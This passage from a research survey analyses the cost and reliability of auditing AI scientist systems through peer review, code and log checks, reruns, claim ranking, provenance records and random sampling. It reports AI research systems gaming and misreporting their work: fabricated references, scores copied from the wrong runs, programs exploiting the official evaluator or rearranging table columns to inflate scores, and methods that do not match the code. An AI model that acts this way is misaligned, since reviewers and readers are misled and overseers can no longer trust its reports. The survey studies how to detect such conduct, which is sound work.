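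In the RECLAIM study, researchers also asked four AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS papers. The researchers chose the cheapest experiment that supported the paper's central claim and set a computing budget of up to 96 H100-hours, or $192. They could take the required computing time directly from only 20 of the papers and estimated it for the other 80.

The agents rarely used the whole budget. In the group with the largest budgets, 48 attempts used 6.2% of the available hours, an average of at most six hours or $12 each, and only one reproduced the result. A small computing bill may therefore mean that the agent gave up early. A failed attempt also doesn't establish that a paper is wrong, since the best agent reproduced only 41% of papers even when all materials were available.

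For small experiments, tokens can cost more than GPU time. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers over five rounds of AI review and runs new experiments between rounds. It costs about $65 per paper, mostly for model calls, and uses one GPU for about nine hours. At $2 an hour, the GPU would account for about $18 of the $65.

The table compares the audits. The dollar figures for STAI-X are the estimates above, and the RECLAIM figure is the maximum computing budget, excluding token costs.

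| Audit | Depth | Model | Tokens | Money | Minutes | Remaining human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReproRepo* | Reads paper and code | GPT-5.5 | – | $1.28–1.53 per paper | – | Confirming the findings |
| ArtifactCopilot (Wu and colleagues) | Runs a representative experiment | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | – | $0.125 per paper | – | Deciding on the badge |
| Artisan (Baek and Pradel) | Regenerates one table | GPT-5.1 | 0.48 million per table | $0.45 per table | 48 (mean) | Reading the script |
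| STAI-X repeat audits (Dong and colleagues) | Reads code, reruns within 30 minutes per result | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.13 million per paper | $15–55 per paper (estimated) | 40.1 (median, with checklists) | Comparing plots, approving requests |
| STAI-X reassessment (Dong and colleagues) | Checks authors' replies and repairs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.09 million per paper | $8–29 per paper (estimated) | 21.9 (median) | Deciding whether to close issues |
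| ICML event (Abid) | Varies by participant | Participants' choice | – | $20 GPU credit for each of 750 participants | – | Directing agents, checking disputed results |
| RECLAIM (Salunkhe and colleagues) | Reruns, retrains or reimplements | Four models | – | Up to $192 per paper for computing | – | Checking the verdict |

### What may differ for AI-generated projects

The STAI-X papers were conference submissions whose authors could fill in a checklist and answer questions. The operators of AI scientist systems may be unable to do either, so the audits with blank checklists may be the better guide to auditing those systems' output. The system could fill in the checklist itself, but an error in its account of the project might then mislead the auditor too.

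Other parts of the audit may be cheaper. If a system saves its scripts, results and running times, the auditor has less to search for and can estimate the cost of a rerun from the log. The system's experiments may also be small. If all 15 hours of a long project by The AI Scientist ran on one H100, repeating them would cost $30.

The discarded runs add work that STAI-X did not include. The RECLAIM study comes closer to a trace-level audit, because Salunkhe and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check the agents' work against their logs, saved outputs and full transcripts. The model took minutes per attempt and could recalculate results from saved files, but it did not rerun the experiments. Human graders scored the same 396 attempts without seeing the model's scores. The model's verdicts on which attempts had reproduced the result matched the graders' with an F1 score of 0.82, a measure that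 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect match.

How the auditor reads the runs can change the number of tokens used by a factor of ten. Suppose a project has 100 runs with logs of 5,000 tokens each, and the agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and paper text. If it opens the logs one at a time and keeps them all in its context, the formula above gives about 27 million tokens, more than an average STAI-X audit uses. The context would also grow to over 500,000 tokens. Reading each log in a fresh session would take only 2.5 million tokens, plus a little for combining the findings.

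A script that extracts the settings and final score of every run would use even fewer tokens. The scores alone would reveal the five-run flaw, but the script could miss a run that silently used only part of the dataset.

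## What code and logs reveal that reading the paper does not, and at what price

Whether an audit of code and logs is worth its extra cost depends on how many more flaws it finds than a careful reading of the paper would.

### The price of reading the paper

Few figures exist for how long an ordinary peer review takes. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reorganising conference reviewing, assumes two hours for a full review. At that rate, three reviews per submission would take about 184,000 hours for the 30,709 papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The assumption is close to the 1.6 hours that reviewers working alone needed in the test of FactReview. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of software engineering researchers, estimates that each researcher writes 25 to 32 reviews a year, which would take 50 to 64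 hours at two hours per review.

AI reviews are far cheaper. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve AI reviewers, and the ones built on commercial models cost between $0.33 and $2.41 per astrophysics paper.

Narrower checks cost even less. *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks four things about a clinical trial paper, including whether a journal has retracted it and whether the researchers registered the trial in time. Checking each additional paper costs under $0.10. People still have to review the results, and they disagreed with the software's result in 13.6% of 514 cases. In one case, the software had matched a medical author to a computer engineer of the same name.

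### What more expensive reading buys

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types, and each type came in a subtle, a clear and a blatant version:

- **Mathematics:** from a flipped sign in a minor term to an equation whose units make no sense.
- **Numbers:** from a small difference between the abstract and the main text to percentages that add up to more than 100.
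- **Citations:** from a slightly wrong value to a reversed conclusion.
- **General issues:** from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the paper.

Each paper had three altered copies, usually with four errors each, and one clean copy. A panel of three language models decided which errors each review had found. One of the researchers checked the panel's decisions for a single paper and agreed with 127 of 132.

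The table gives the results for astrophysics, the only field with published costs per reviewer. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Skepthical is the researchers' own reviewer. The last column is the share of flags on clean copies that were clearly wrong, not the share of sound papers flagged.

| Reviewer | Cost per paper | Minutes | Planted errors found | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
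| One model call, one-sentence prompt (average of three models) | $0.45 | 1 | 36.4% | 5.6% |
| One model call, detailed prompt (average of three models) | $0.55 | 2 | 50.6% | 4.7% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | $0.33 | 1.4 | 28.8% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | $1.73 | 8.7 | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| Skepthical | $2.41 | 24 | 70.6% | 2.8% |

With the detailed prompt, which was almost 6,000 words long, Claude Code cost about five times as much and took about six times as long, but it found more than twice as many errors. It read the paper and wrote a review with either prompt, but with the detailed one it also wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check mathematics and numbers. For an extra $1.40 per paper, it found about 1.3 more errors in each altered copy, or roughly $1.10 per additional error.

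A 471-word prompt that only listed the kinds of error to look for brought much of the same improvement. With it, Claude Code found 53.1% of the errors, but 16.7% of its flags were wrong. The rest of the detailed instructions therefore mainly reduced false alarms, which people have to spend time checking.

Skepthical has separate modules for different kinds of error, and one of them must download and read the cited papers. Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer found more than 26.7%. Claude Code had access to the same papers online but never opened them.

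Spending more is not always the best way to find more errors. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. On the machine learning papers, a single call to GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt found 81.1% of the errors and Skepthical found 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What a reader can catch without the code

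Reading a paper can catch contradictions, miscalculations and many false citations. On the machine learning papers, the best reviewers found 91% of the numerical errors and 60% of the citation errors.

Fabricated references are common in some AI-generated papers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 39 computer science papers each and inspected all 117. They found fabricated references in 8% of the papers by Codex, 36% of those by Claude Code and 72% of those by Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. A reader could have found a serious problem in about 45 of the papers by looking up the references.

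A reader can also spot weak comparisons, such as a method tested on one small dataset with one model. Zhang and colleagues found this was the main weakness of the Codex papers. The benchmark of AI reviewers did not test for it, because there is no agreement on how many experiments are enough.

Some problems are visible only to a reader who knows the field. *ScientistOne* describes an AI-generated paper that reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scores run from 0 to 1. The paper defined its own scoring method and compared methods consistently, so a reader unfamiliar with the benchmark might have missed the problem.

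Zubeldia and colleagues planted all their errors in the text of the papers, so their benchmark did not test for flaws that appear only in the code or logs. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) gives an example of such a flaw: invented ablation studies, which are experiments in which researchers remove one part of a method to see whether it matters.

### The same projects with and without code and logs

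Luo and colleagues measured how much the code and logs add. They tested for four flaws, using 200 projects for each, of which half had the flaw:

- **Inappropriate benchmark selection:** the system chose datasets that would make its method look good.
- **Data leakage:** information from the test data reached the training process.
- **Metric misuse:** the system reported a measure of success because it was favourable, even though another fitted the research goal better.
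- **Post-hoc selection bias:** the system reported only its best result, as in the five-run example.

The projects came from The AI Scientist v2 and another research system, Agent Laboratory. In separate experiments, both had made choices that would be hard to see in a finished paper. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it chose a dataset, Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list it was given, however the list was ordered. A reader of the paper would see the four datasets and perhaps a justification, but not the list.

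Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project under two conditions. In both, it received the task description, the paper and rules for detecting one particular flaw, and had to answer yes or no and give its evidence. In one condition, it also received the code and logs.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper only | Flawed / sound projects flagged, paper only | Accuracy, with code and logs | Flawed / sound projects flagged, with code and logs |
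|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 67% / 52% | 72.5% | 87% / 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% / 56% | 80.0% | 83% / 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42% / 44% | 73.5% | 76% / 29% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 32% / 25% | 70.0% | 67% / 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 47.0% / 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% / 30.0% |

With only the paper, the model flagged 188 of the 400 flawed projects and 177 of the 400 sound ones, which is barely better than flagging projects at random. If 10% of projects were flawed, only about 10.5% of the paper-only flags would be correct. The check is cheap, but it would give an editor almost no information about whether a project has one of these flaws.

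The paper helped most with benchmark selection, probably because it names the datasets. For post-hoc selection bias, the code and logs more than doubled the share of flawed projects that the model caught, while false alarms hardly changed. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, by 34.5 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues write that the logs helped most with selection and metrics, and that the code helped further where the implementation was wrong. Their published rates cover only the two together, so we cannot tell how much the logs alone would help.

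### How far the result can be trusted

Part of the gain may come from how Luo and colleagues built the test. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers inserted both by hand. To create a leak, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. They do not mention changing the paper. If they left it alone, it held no sign of the leak, and a check of the paper alone could do no better than chance. A leak made by hand may also be easier to find in code than one a system creates by accident.

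The results fit this concern. Accuracy rose by 34.5 and 24.5 points for the two flaws that the researchers say they inserted, but by only 15 and 16.5 points for the other two. The gain may therefore be smaller for flaws that systems produce themselves.

The statistical evidence is also weaker for those other two flaws, though chance is still an unlikely explanation. The paper puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance below one in ten million for each of the four flaws. Applying the same test to the published accuracies gives roughly one in 400 for benchmark selection and one in 1,000 for post-hoc selection bias, before correcting for the four tests.

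The model was also told which flaw to look for. An auditor with a new project would have to run all four checks, and each adds false alarms. If those false alarms were independent, about 77% of sound projects would get at least one flag, even if the auditor had the code and logs.

The prompt for post-hoc selection bias, as printed in the paper, mistakenly ends by asking whether the audited paper involves data leakage. If the experiment used that wording, the check might have done better with a correct prompt.

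All the projects came from two systems working on the same artificial task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes. Luo and colleagues chose this task so that the systems could not have seen the answers in their training data, but they warn against assuming that the results apply to other systems or fields. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and newer models may do better with the code and logs, but they would improve little on the paper-only check when the paper contains no sign of the flaw.

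### Evidence from newer models

The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a replication. An AI reviewer from Stanford scored the 117 papers from 0 to 10 based on the text alone. On these scores, Claude Code's papers matched the average human submission to the ICLR 2025 conference. Three newer agents then reviewed each paper with access to its code and logs. The average score fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's.

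The two sets of scores came from different reviewers with different instructions, so the code and logs may explain only part of the drop. The human inspection is stronger evidence. Two of the researchers checked each paper against its files and found results that did not match in 5% of the Codex papers, 31% of the Claude Code papers and 77% of the Kimi Code papers, or about 44 of the 117 papers overall.

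Comparing a report's numbers with its files misses errors that are also in the files. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a script traced each reported number to its source and caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log. It caught none of the 25 reports whose results file and log contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21.

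The same study suggests that false alarms remain a problem for newer models. An auditor based on a 2026 OpenAI model, reading each scientific program once, flagged 61.7% of the defective programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. The auditor saw the code and a description of the task, but no paper or logs, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of Luo and colleagues.

Reading code also reveals errors in work by human scientists. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes a program that looks for common mistakes in scientific code. The program found confirmed bugs in 12 of 17 published papers that its developers had not used to refine it. Its reliability varied, and only 11% of its flags about model training were correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and praised several of the reviews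 for finding discrepancies in the code. One AI reviewer noticed that the code might not detect a genetic signal in the way the paper described.

*ScientistOne* also describes a flaw that a rerun alone could easily miss. One paper reported a score of 3,311, and an independent evaluation gave 3,214, about 3% lower, but the code implemented a completely different algorithm from the one in the paper.

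The logs are often unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found that 83% of them release their code, but only 38% release execution traces and random seeds, the starting values needed to repeat a run exactly. Without the traces, an outside auditor can read any released code but can't look for unreported runs.

### The cost of each additional flaw

The next table compares the cost of reading a paper with the cost of deeper audits. The human hours are the middle estimates from the section on human audits. The ratios use a $0.45 AI review as the baseline, and they are only rough because the automated figures come from different studies of different papers.

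| Depth | Human hours | Ratio to reading | Automated cost | Ratio to a $0.45 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper | 1.6 | 1 | $0.45 | 1 |
| Reading the paper and code | – | – | $1.28–1.53 | About 3 |
| Rerunning one set of results | 3.7 | 2.3 | $0.45 per table | 1 |
| Reading the code and rerunning the main results | 7 | 4.4 | $15–55 (estimated) | 33–122 |
| Auditing the full trace | 15 | 9.4 | $20–60 (assumed) | 44–133 |
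| Repeating from the start | – | – | Up to $192 for computing | Up to 427 |

Baek and Pradel's figure of $0.45 for a rerun applies to relatively easy papers. The figure for a full trace is the estimate for a STAI-X audit plus $5, which is enough to pay for reading 100 logs in separate sessions at $2 per million tokens. The ratios to a $0.45 review are high mainly because that review is so cheap. A STAI-X audit costs 6 to 23 times as much as a $2.41 review by Skepthical.

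A higher price may be worthwhile if the audit finds enough additional flaws. The cost of each one is

**K = (C_A − C_R) / (p × (t_A − t_R))**

C_A is the cost of auditing one project, and C_R is the cost of reading its paper. Both include the human time needed to settle flags. The base rate of the flaw is p. Auditing catches a share t_A of flawed projects, and reading catches a share t_R.

With the average rates that Luo and colleagues measured and a base rate of 10%, the formula's denominator is 0.1 × (0.783 − 0.470), or about 0.031. The audit then finds one additional flaw for about every 32 projects, so each extra dollar spent per project adds about $32 to the cost of finding an additional flaw. At a base rate of 30%, it adds about $11.

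This probably overstates the cost, because it credits the paper-only check with flags that nobody could confirm without opening the code. Without those flags, t_R is zero and the audit finds one additional flaw for every 13 projects at a base rate of 10%.

Luo and colleagues do not report the length of their prompts or what the experiment cost. If one project's code and logs total 150,000 tokens, including them in a prompt costs $0.30 at $2 per million tokens. Each additional flaw detected would then cost about $10 in tokens.

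No study has measured what share of these flaws the deeper audits catch. If a STAI-X audit caught the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the code and logs, each additional flaw caught would cost about $470 to $1,750 in tokens. A person who reads the code and reruns the main results spends 5.4 hours more than someone who reads only the paper. At the same detection rates, that person would spend about 170 hours per additional flaw caught, or 58 hours if 30% of projects are flawed.

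## Checking the most important claims first

An auditor who can't check every claim in a project can rank the claims and start with those where an error would mislead readers most. In the FactReview study, the papers with full claim lists had about 122 checkable claims each, and an error in many of these would do little damage.

### From a paper to a list of claims

*ScientistOne* sorts claims into four types according to the evidence they need. A citation claim needs a source that exists and matches the paper's description of it. A numerical claim needs a recorded output, such as a line in a log. A claim about the method needs code that does what the text describes, and a conclusion has to follow from the other claims. If the parts of a statement need different evidence, FactReview splits it into separate claims.

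The table does this for the invented image classifier, whose paper reported only the best of five runs. It assumes that the standard method's 80.0% came from an earlier paper, and the times are also assumptions.

| Claim | Type | Evidence | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier paper reports 80.0% for the standard method | Citation | The earlier paper | 10 minutes |
| The new method reaches 83.1% | Number | The log of training runs | 15 minutes to read, 4 hours to rerun |
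| Only the training differs from the standard method | Method | The training scripts | 1 hour |
| The new method improves accuracy by 3.1 points | Conclusion | The three claims above | 10 minutes after the others |

The auditor starts with the conclusion and works backwards to the numbers, the runs that produced them, and the code and data behind those runs. This shows which results the conclusion depends on.

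An auditor can reject some conclusions at the first step, by comparing numbers in the paper without opening the code. The paper on 3D city scenes that Yue and colleagues used as a case study credited the largest gain in image quality to its language model for urban scenes. In the paper's own ablation, removing that model worsened the quality score by 4.49 points, but removing the component that improves textures worsened it by 15.38.

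### The ranking rule

Each possible check gets a score:

**score = chance the claim is wrong × harm if readers believe it × chance the check finds the error ÷ cost of the check**

The first three terms give the harm the check is expected to prevent, and dividing by the hours the check takes gives the harm prevented per hour. The auditor can measure harm on any scale, because only the ratios between claims affect the order.

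In this invented example, all three checks are equally likely to find an error, so the scores leave out that term.

| Claim | Chance of error | Harm | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | 30% | 100 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Ablation | 30% | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Minor setting | 10% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A five-hour budget is enough to check the headline result and the ablation. If the checks catch every error, they prevent 33 units of expected harm. Checking ten minor settings would also take five hours but would prevent only two units.

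Taking the highest score first can lead the auditor to choose the wrong checks when one check needs most of the available time. Suppose the auditor has four hours and the ablation takes 15 minutes to check. The ablation then scores 12 and comes first, which leaves too little time for the headline result. Checking the ablation and the minor setting prevents 3.2 units of harm, while checking the headline result alone would have prevented 30. When time is short, the auditor should therefore compare combinations of checks.

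The chance of finding the error matters when there are several ways to check the same claim. Suppose reading the list of runs takes 15 minutes and has a 50% chance of finding an error in the headline result, while a rerun takes four hours and has a 30% chance. Reading the list scores 60 and the rerun scores 2.25, so reading the list comes first. If the list shows no problem, the chance that the headline result is wrong falls from 30% to about 18%. The rerun's score then drops to 1.3, assuming the two checks miss errors independently. If the ablation check also has a 50% chance of finding an error, it scores 1.5 and comes next.

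A flaw in a seemingly minor claim may undermine the main one, and ranking can account for this if the harm score includes the effect on other results. Suppose the minor setting in the table decides which images go into the test set. Every accuracy figure depends on it, so an error there could do as much harm as an error in the headline result. Raising the setting's harm from 2 to 100 gives it a score of 20 and moves it to the top of the list.

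The auditor should therefore estimate how much harm an error in each claim would do only after working out which claims depend on which. Data splits, evaluation scripts and the rule for choosing the final run often affect many numbers at once. The auditor may still miss some of these dependencies, which is one reason to check a few randomly chosen low-ranked claims.

### Deciding which claims matter

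FactReview uses a simpler ranking. It labels claims as core if they directly support the paper's main contribution or main findings. It runs the planned experiments for core claims first, and among equally important experiments, it starts with those that are ready to run. FactReview trains a model only for a core claim, and only if the training fits the budget. For other claims, it can evaluate an existing model or analyse saved results. If an experiment can't run, FactReview reports the reason, such as missing data.

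Even a core claim can sometimes be tested with just two runs of a program. The city-scene paper claimed that users could control the scenes with written instructions. FactReview ran the program once with "university campus" and once with "industrial district", keeping everything else fixed. In both runs, the program passed the same descriptions to the part that draws the textures, so FactReview marked the claim as questionable.

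Yue and colleagues also tested whether checking secondary claims would find more problems. On the 60 papers with full claim lists, the extra checks raised the share of flawed or questionable claims that FactReview caught from 77.0% to 78.3%, but lowered the share of sound claims it labelled as supported from 78.1% to 76.6%. The time and token budget stayed the same, so the extra checks may have left less for core claims. The small gain supports checking core claims first, though this measure counts all problems equally, regardless of their potential harm.

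The auditor also has to decide when to give up on a check. For the 28 papers with code, FactReview planned 56 experiments, and 24 gave usable evidence without repairs. The first round of repairs made seven more usable, the second four and the third one. After two failed repairs, an auditor may do better to move on to the next claim.

Researchers who repeat published studies face a similar choice. In *Deciding What to Replicate* (2023), Isager and colleagues define a claim's replication value as the greatest benefit researchers could expect from replicating it. This value depends on how useful certainty about the claim would be and how uncertain the claim is now. These two factors roughly correspond to harm and chance of error in the ranking rule. Isager and colleagues later proposed estimating the usefulness of certainty from citations and the current uncertainty from sample size.

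Citations can't show how important an AI-generated paper is if nobody has read it yet, and predicting which new papers will become influential is difficult. Within one project, an auditor can usually tell which claims the main conclusion depends on, but choosing between projects requires guessing who will use the results and for what. For the second part of the formula, an auditor of machine learning papers could use the number of training runs in place of sample size.

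These guesses can be somewhat wrong without changing the ranking. In the example above, the headline result stays first unless the harm from a wrong ablation is more than 25, which is two and a half times the assumed value.

### How often each kind of claim fails

An auditor can estimate the chance of error from failure rates in earlier audits. Google researchers provide such rates in *ScientistOne*, a paper that describes an AI scientist system of the same name and audits it along with four others. Each system used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computer systems problems, such as finding a cheap way to send data between cloud providers.

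The audit consisted of four checks:

- **Score:** a model extracted the main score from the paper, and the auditors ran the submitted program five times with the official evaluator. They accepted a difference of up to 1%, or more if the program's own scores varied widely.
- **Task rules:** five model judgments decided by majority whether the program broke the rules, for example by exploiting the evaluator.
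- **References:** software looked up every reference in scholarly databases, and a model examined the near-misses.
- **Method:** a model compared the method section with the code several times, and the majority verdict counted. Only a fundamentally different algorithm counted as a mismatch.

The score check left out one of the five problems because its score depends on the speed of the computer.

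| System | Scores confirmed | Papers breaking task rules | Fabricated references | Methods matching the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

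These rates suggest that an auditor should start in different places for different systems. For DeepScientist, one of 12 scores failed, while ten of 15 method descriptions did. If both claims matter equally, cost the same to check and have errors that are equally easy to catch, checking the method has eight times the priority. For AI-Researcher, the two failure rates are close, at 25% and 20%. The rates are rough starting points because they come from few papers in one field.

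Some failures have causes that an auditor can look for. DeepScientist had tools for finding references, but its agent used them in none of the 15 writing sessions and relied on the model's memory instead. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent had no access to the logic of the finished program, so it invented algorithm names and used information about the experiments to describe the methods.

Some scores failed the check without being false. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed because they needed helper files missing from the submitted code. In other cases, the system had used a modified evaluator, or random variation exceeded the tolerance.

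The results for The AI Scientist v2 need the most caution. Its developers built it for machine learning experiments, so the Google researchers had to rewrite many of its instructions and added the official evaluator to its starting code. In all ten papers with rule violations, the system's program called this evaluator to tune its own settings. *ScientistOne* therefore advises against comparing this system with the others on task rules or methods.

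The audit also missed some failures. People confirmed the flags from the first three checks and reviewed a sample of the method verdicts, but nobody measured how many flaws the checks overlooked. In one task, programs from three systems inflated their scores by rearranging table columns, and the evaluator didn't detect this. A paper counted as breaking the rules only if three of the five judgments agreed that it did. AI-Researcher's paper reached that threshold, while DeepScientist's received two votes and ScientistOne's received one, so DeepScientist and ScientistOne have zeros in the table despite using the same trick.

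### Tracing one number

An auditor can trace a paper's reported score to the code behind it. One paper by The AI Scientist v2, on distributing language models across processors, reported a score of 25.39, where higher is better. The version of the code that the system had selected scored 22.79. The reported score was about 11% higher, which exceeded the 1% difference that the audit normally allowed.

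The auditors then searched the project's stored results for 25.39. They found it in the summary of the ablation experiments, listed as the score for a version of the program with one part of its starting procedure removed. The model that wrote the paper had received summaries from all four stages of the project and had taken the score from the wrong version.

The score was real, so an auditor who checked only that it appeared somewhere in the project would have accepted it. The auditor has to confirm that the code the paper describes produced the score.

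The same kind of mix-up explained four of the system's seven failed scores. In one of these, the paper reported a score 4.7% too low, so the writing model did not always pick a flattering number.

The Google researchers may have contributed to the mismatches, because they changed how the system chose its final program but did not regenerate the papers. In all 15 projects, the new rule chose a different algorithm from the one the writing model had worked from. *ScientistOne* still treats the score comparison as valid, but the failure rate may be lower when the system runs as its developers intended.

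### Links from claims to evidence

The search for 25.39 would have been shorter if the paper had linked the score to its source. Such a link, stored when the system writes the claim, is called a provenance record. ScientistOne adds one to each sentence that contains an experimental number, and the record identifies the relevant line of the experimental log. Software then compares the number in the sentence with the one in the log.

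The 15 ScientistOne papers contained 639 numerical claims, or about 43 each, and 627 of them (98.1%) matched the log. Most of the 12 failures were due to errors in the checking software, which, for example, treated the "80GB" in a processor's name as a result. The researchers found that at most two to four were real mismatches.

How much time the links save an auditor depends on how long each search takes. Assuming that finding the source of a number takes five minutes without a link and one minute with it, checking 43 numbers would take 43 minutes instead of about three and a half hours. The links would then save almost three of the 15 hours in the middle estimate for a full human audit.

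Links can also change the order of the checks. If a link cuts the time needed to check the minor setting in the example from 30 minutes to three, the setting's score rises from 0.4 to 4 and it moves ahead of the ablation. The headline result's score rises much less if most of its four hours go into a rerun.

But a correct link doesn't guarantee a sound claim. In the five-run example, the 83.1% would link to a real log line, and the auditor would still have to look for the other four runs. The software accepts differences of up to 5%, so it would pass a paper that reported 83.1% when the linked line contained 80.2%. That difference would account for almost all of the claimed improvement. ScientistOne also removes the links from the finished paper, so an outside auditor needs the draft or a separate list.

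*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* tests how much an auditor can verify with a fixed budget. It describes XCIENTIST, a research system that records the links between source passages, design changes, code and results. For each system's main claims, the audit checked whether the cited sources supported the idea, whether the code implemented it, and whether the experiments supported the conclusion. Each record in the table is one claim checked on one of these three points. When there wasn't enough evidence for a verdict, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, searched further with web access.

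| System | Records checked | Unresolved at first | Later supported | Later contradicted | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 26 (7.2%) | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 56 (50.5%) | 39 | 8 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 65 (58.6%) | 46 | 10 | 9 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 51 (41.8%) | 28 | 16 | 7 |

A longer search found support for 135 of the 198 claims that the first audit had left unresolved, and it contradicted 35. If these results are typical, poor records mainly make an audit longer, but they also hide some real errors.

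People then reviewed 20 selected records and changed six of the verdicts, all to "supported". In five cases, they had found run records or results that the automated audit lacked.

XCIENTIST's developers ran the comparison, and each system was judged on its own claims. They did not test XCIENTIST without its links, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the links.

### The cost and reliability of the records

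Keeping records also takes work. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, propose recording the research process as it happens. Researchers save every change in a version history, link each claim to its evidence, and use scripts to insert the numbers into the text. Zhou and Yu argue that AI tools can now do much of this cheaply, but say they did not measure the cost. Some of the cost data they had planned to collect were unavailable. The time an auditor saves therefore can't yet be compared with the cost of producing the records.

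Their own project shows how incomplete such records can be. All 167 registered claims had evidence attached, but a reviewer who examined 30 of them found the evidence sufficient for only ten. Software also found 398 sentences in the manuscript that looked like claims, and 247 of them were not in the register. Zhou and Yu evaluated their own project, so an outside auditor might have reached different figures.

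The 98.1% match rate for ScientistOne measures how often two numbers agree, which is much easier to check than whether the evidence is sufficient. Checking sufficiency takes judgment, and a link only reduces the time spent finding the evidence.

A more basic objection is that the audited system writes its own records, so the paper and the log can match even when the result is wrong. ScientistOne's own claim checker also missed a serious error in one of the 15 papers. The paper described a search guided by a language model, but the code followed a fixed routing procedure and never called a model.

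Zhou and Yu store a hash of each file, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. A hash can't reveal that an entry was false when the system wrote it. To guard against false entries, a separate program that the AI system can't edit could write the logs. Auditors can also rerun the most important results, as the Google researchers did for the main scores of 12 ScientistOne papers. All 12 matched. Those reruns are independent evidence for the 12 scores, but most of the other numbers in the papers still depend on the system's own log.

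## What auditing a random sample can and cannot establish

Checking the most important claims first shortens each audit, but a conference that receives thousands of AI-generated projects may still have time to audit only a few dozen. If it chooses those at random, it can estimate how common flaws are in the whole batch, but it learns very little about any particular project outside the sample. If it estimates that 10% of the batch is flawed, each unaudited project has about a 10% chance of being flawed, and anyone who wants to build on one has to audit it.

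*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives a formula for the chance that a patient with a negative test is healthy, and the same formula works for papers. With access to code and logs, the checker that Luo and colleagues tested caught 78.3% of flawed projects and flagged 30.0% of sound ones. If 10% of papers are flawed, a paper that passes this check still has about a 3% chance of being flawed.

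### How many projects to audit

Suppose that a share p of a large batch is flawed and that the auditor never makes a mistake. One randomly chosen project is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed project, that second probability has to be 5% or less, which gives

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

The table rounds n up. The cost figures assume that a full trace audit takes 15 human hours or, if automated, costs $20 to $60.

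| Flaw rate | Audits needed | Human hours | Automated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 435 | $580–1,740 |
| 5% | 59 | 885 | $1,180–3,540 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,485 | $5,980–17,940 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 44,925 | $59,900–179,700 |

If 29 audits find no flaws, the same formula lets the auditor be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below about 10%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of audits (the "rule of three"). A clean sample can't establish that the rest of the batch has no flaws. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that even 520 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.57%.

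Manufacturers use similar rules, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a shipment. A strict rule also rejects many good batches. If a conference accepts a batch only when all 29 audited projects are sound, it will reject 44% of batches in which 2% of projects are flawed. Auditing 46 projects and allowing one to be flawed gives the same protection against a 10% flaw rate, but rejects only 23% of those batches with a 2% flaw rate.

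The number of audits needed hardly depends on batch size once the batch is large, because each draw has about the same chance of hitting a flawed project whether there are 1,000 projects or a million. If AI scientist systems produce ten times as many papers, the same 29 audits still support the same conclusion about the whole batch. A small batch needs fewer audits, such as 25 for a batch of 100, because each sound project the auditor sets aside noticeably raises the share of flawed ones among the rest.

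Estimating the flaw rate takes more audits than finding one flawed project. To get within a margin d of the true rate with 95% confidence, the auditor needs

**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²**

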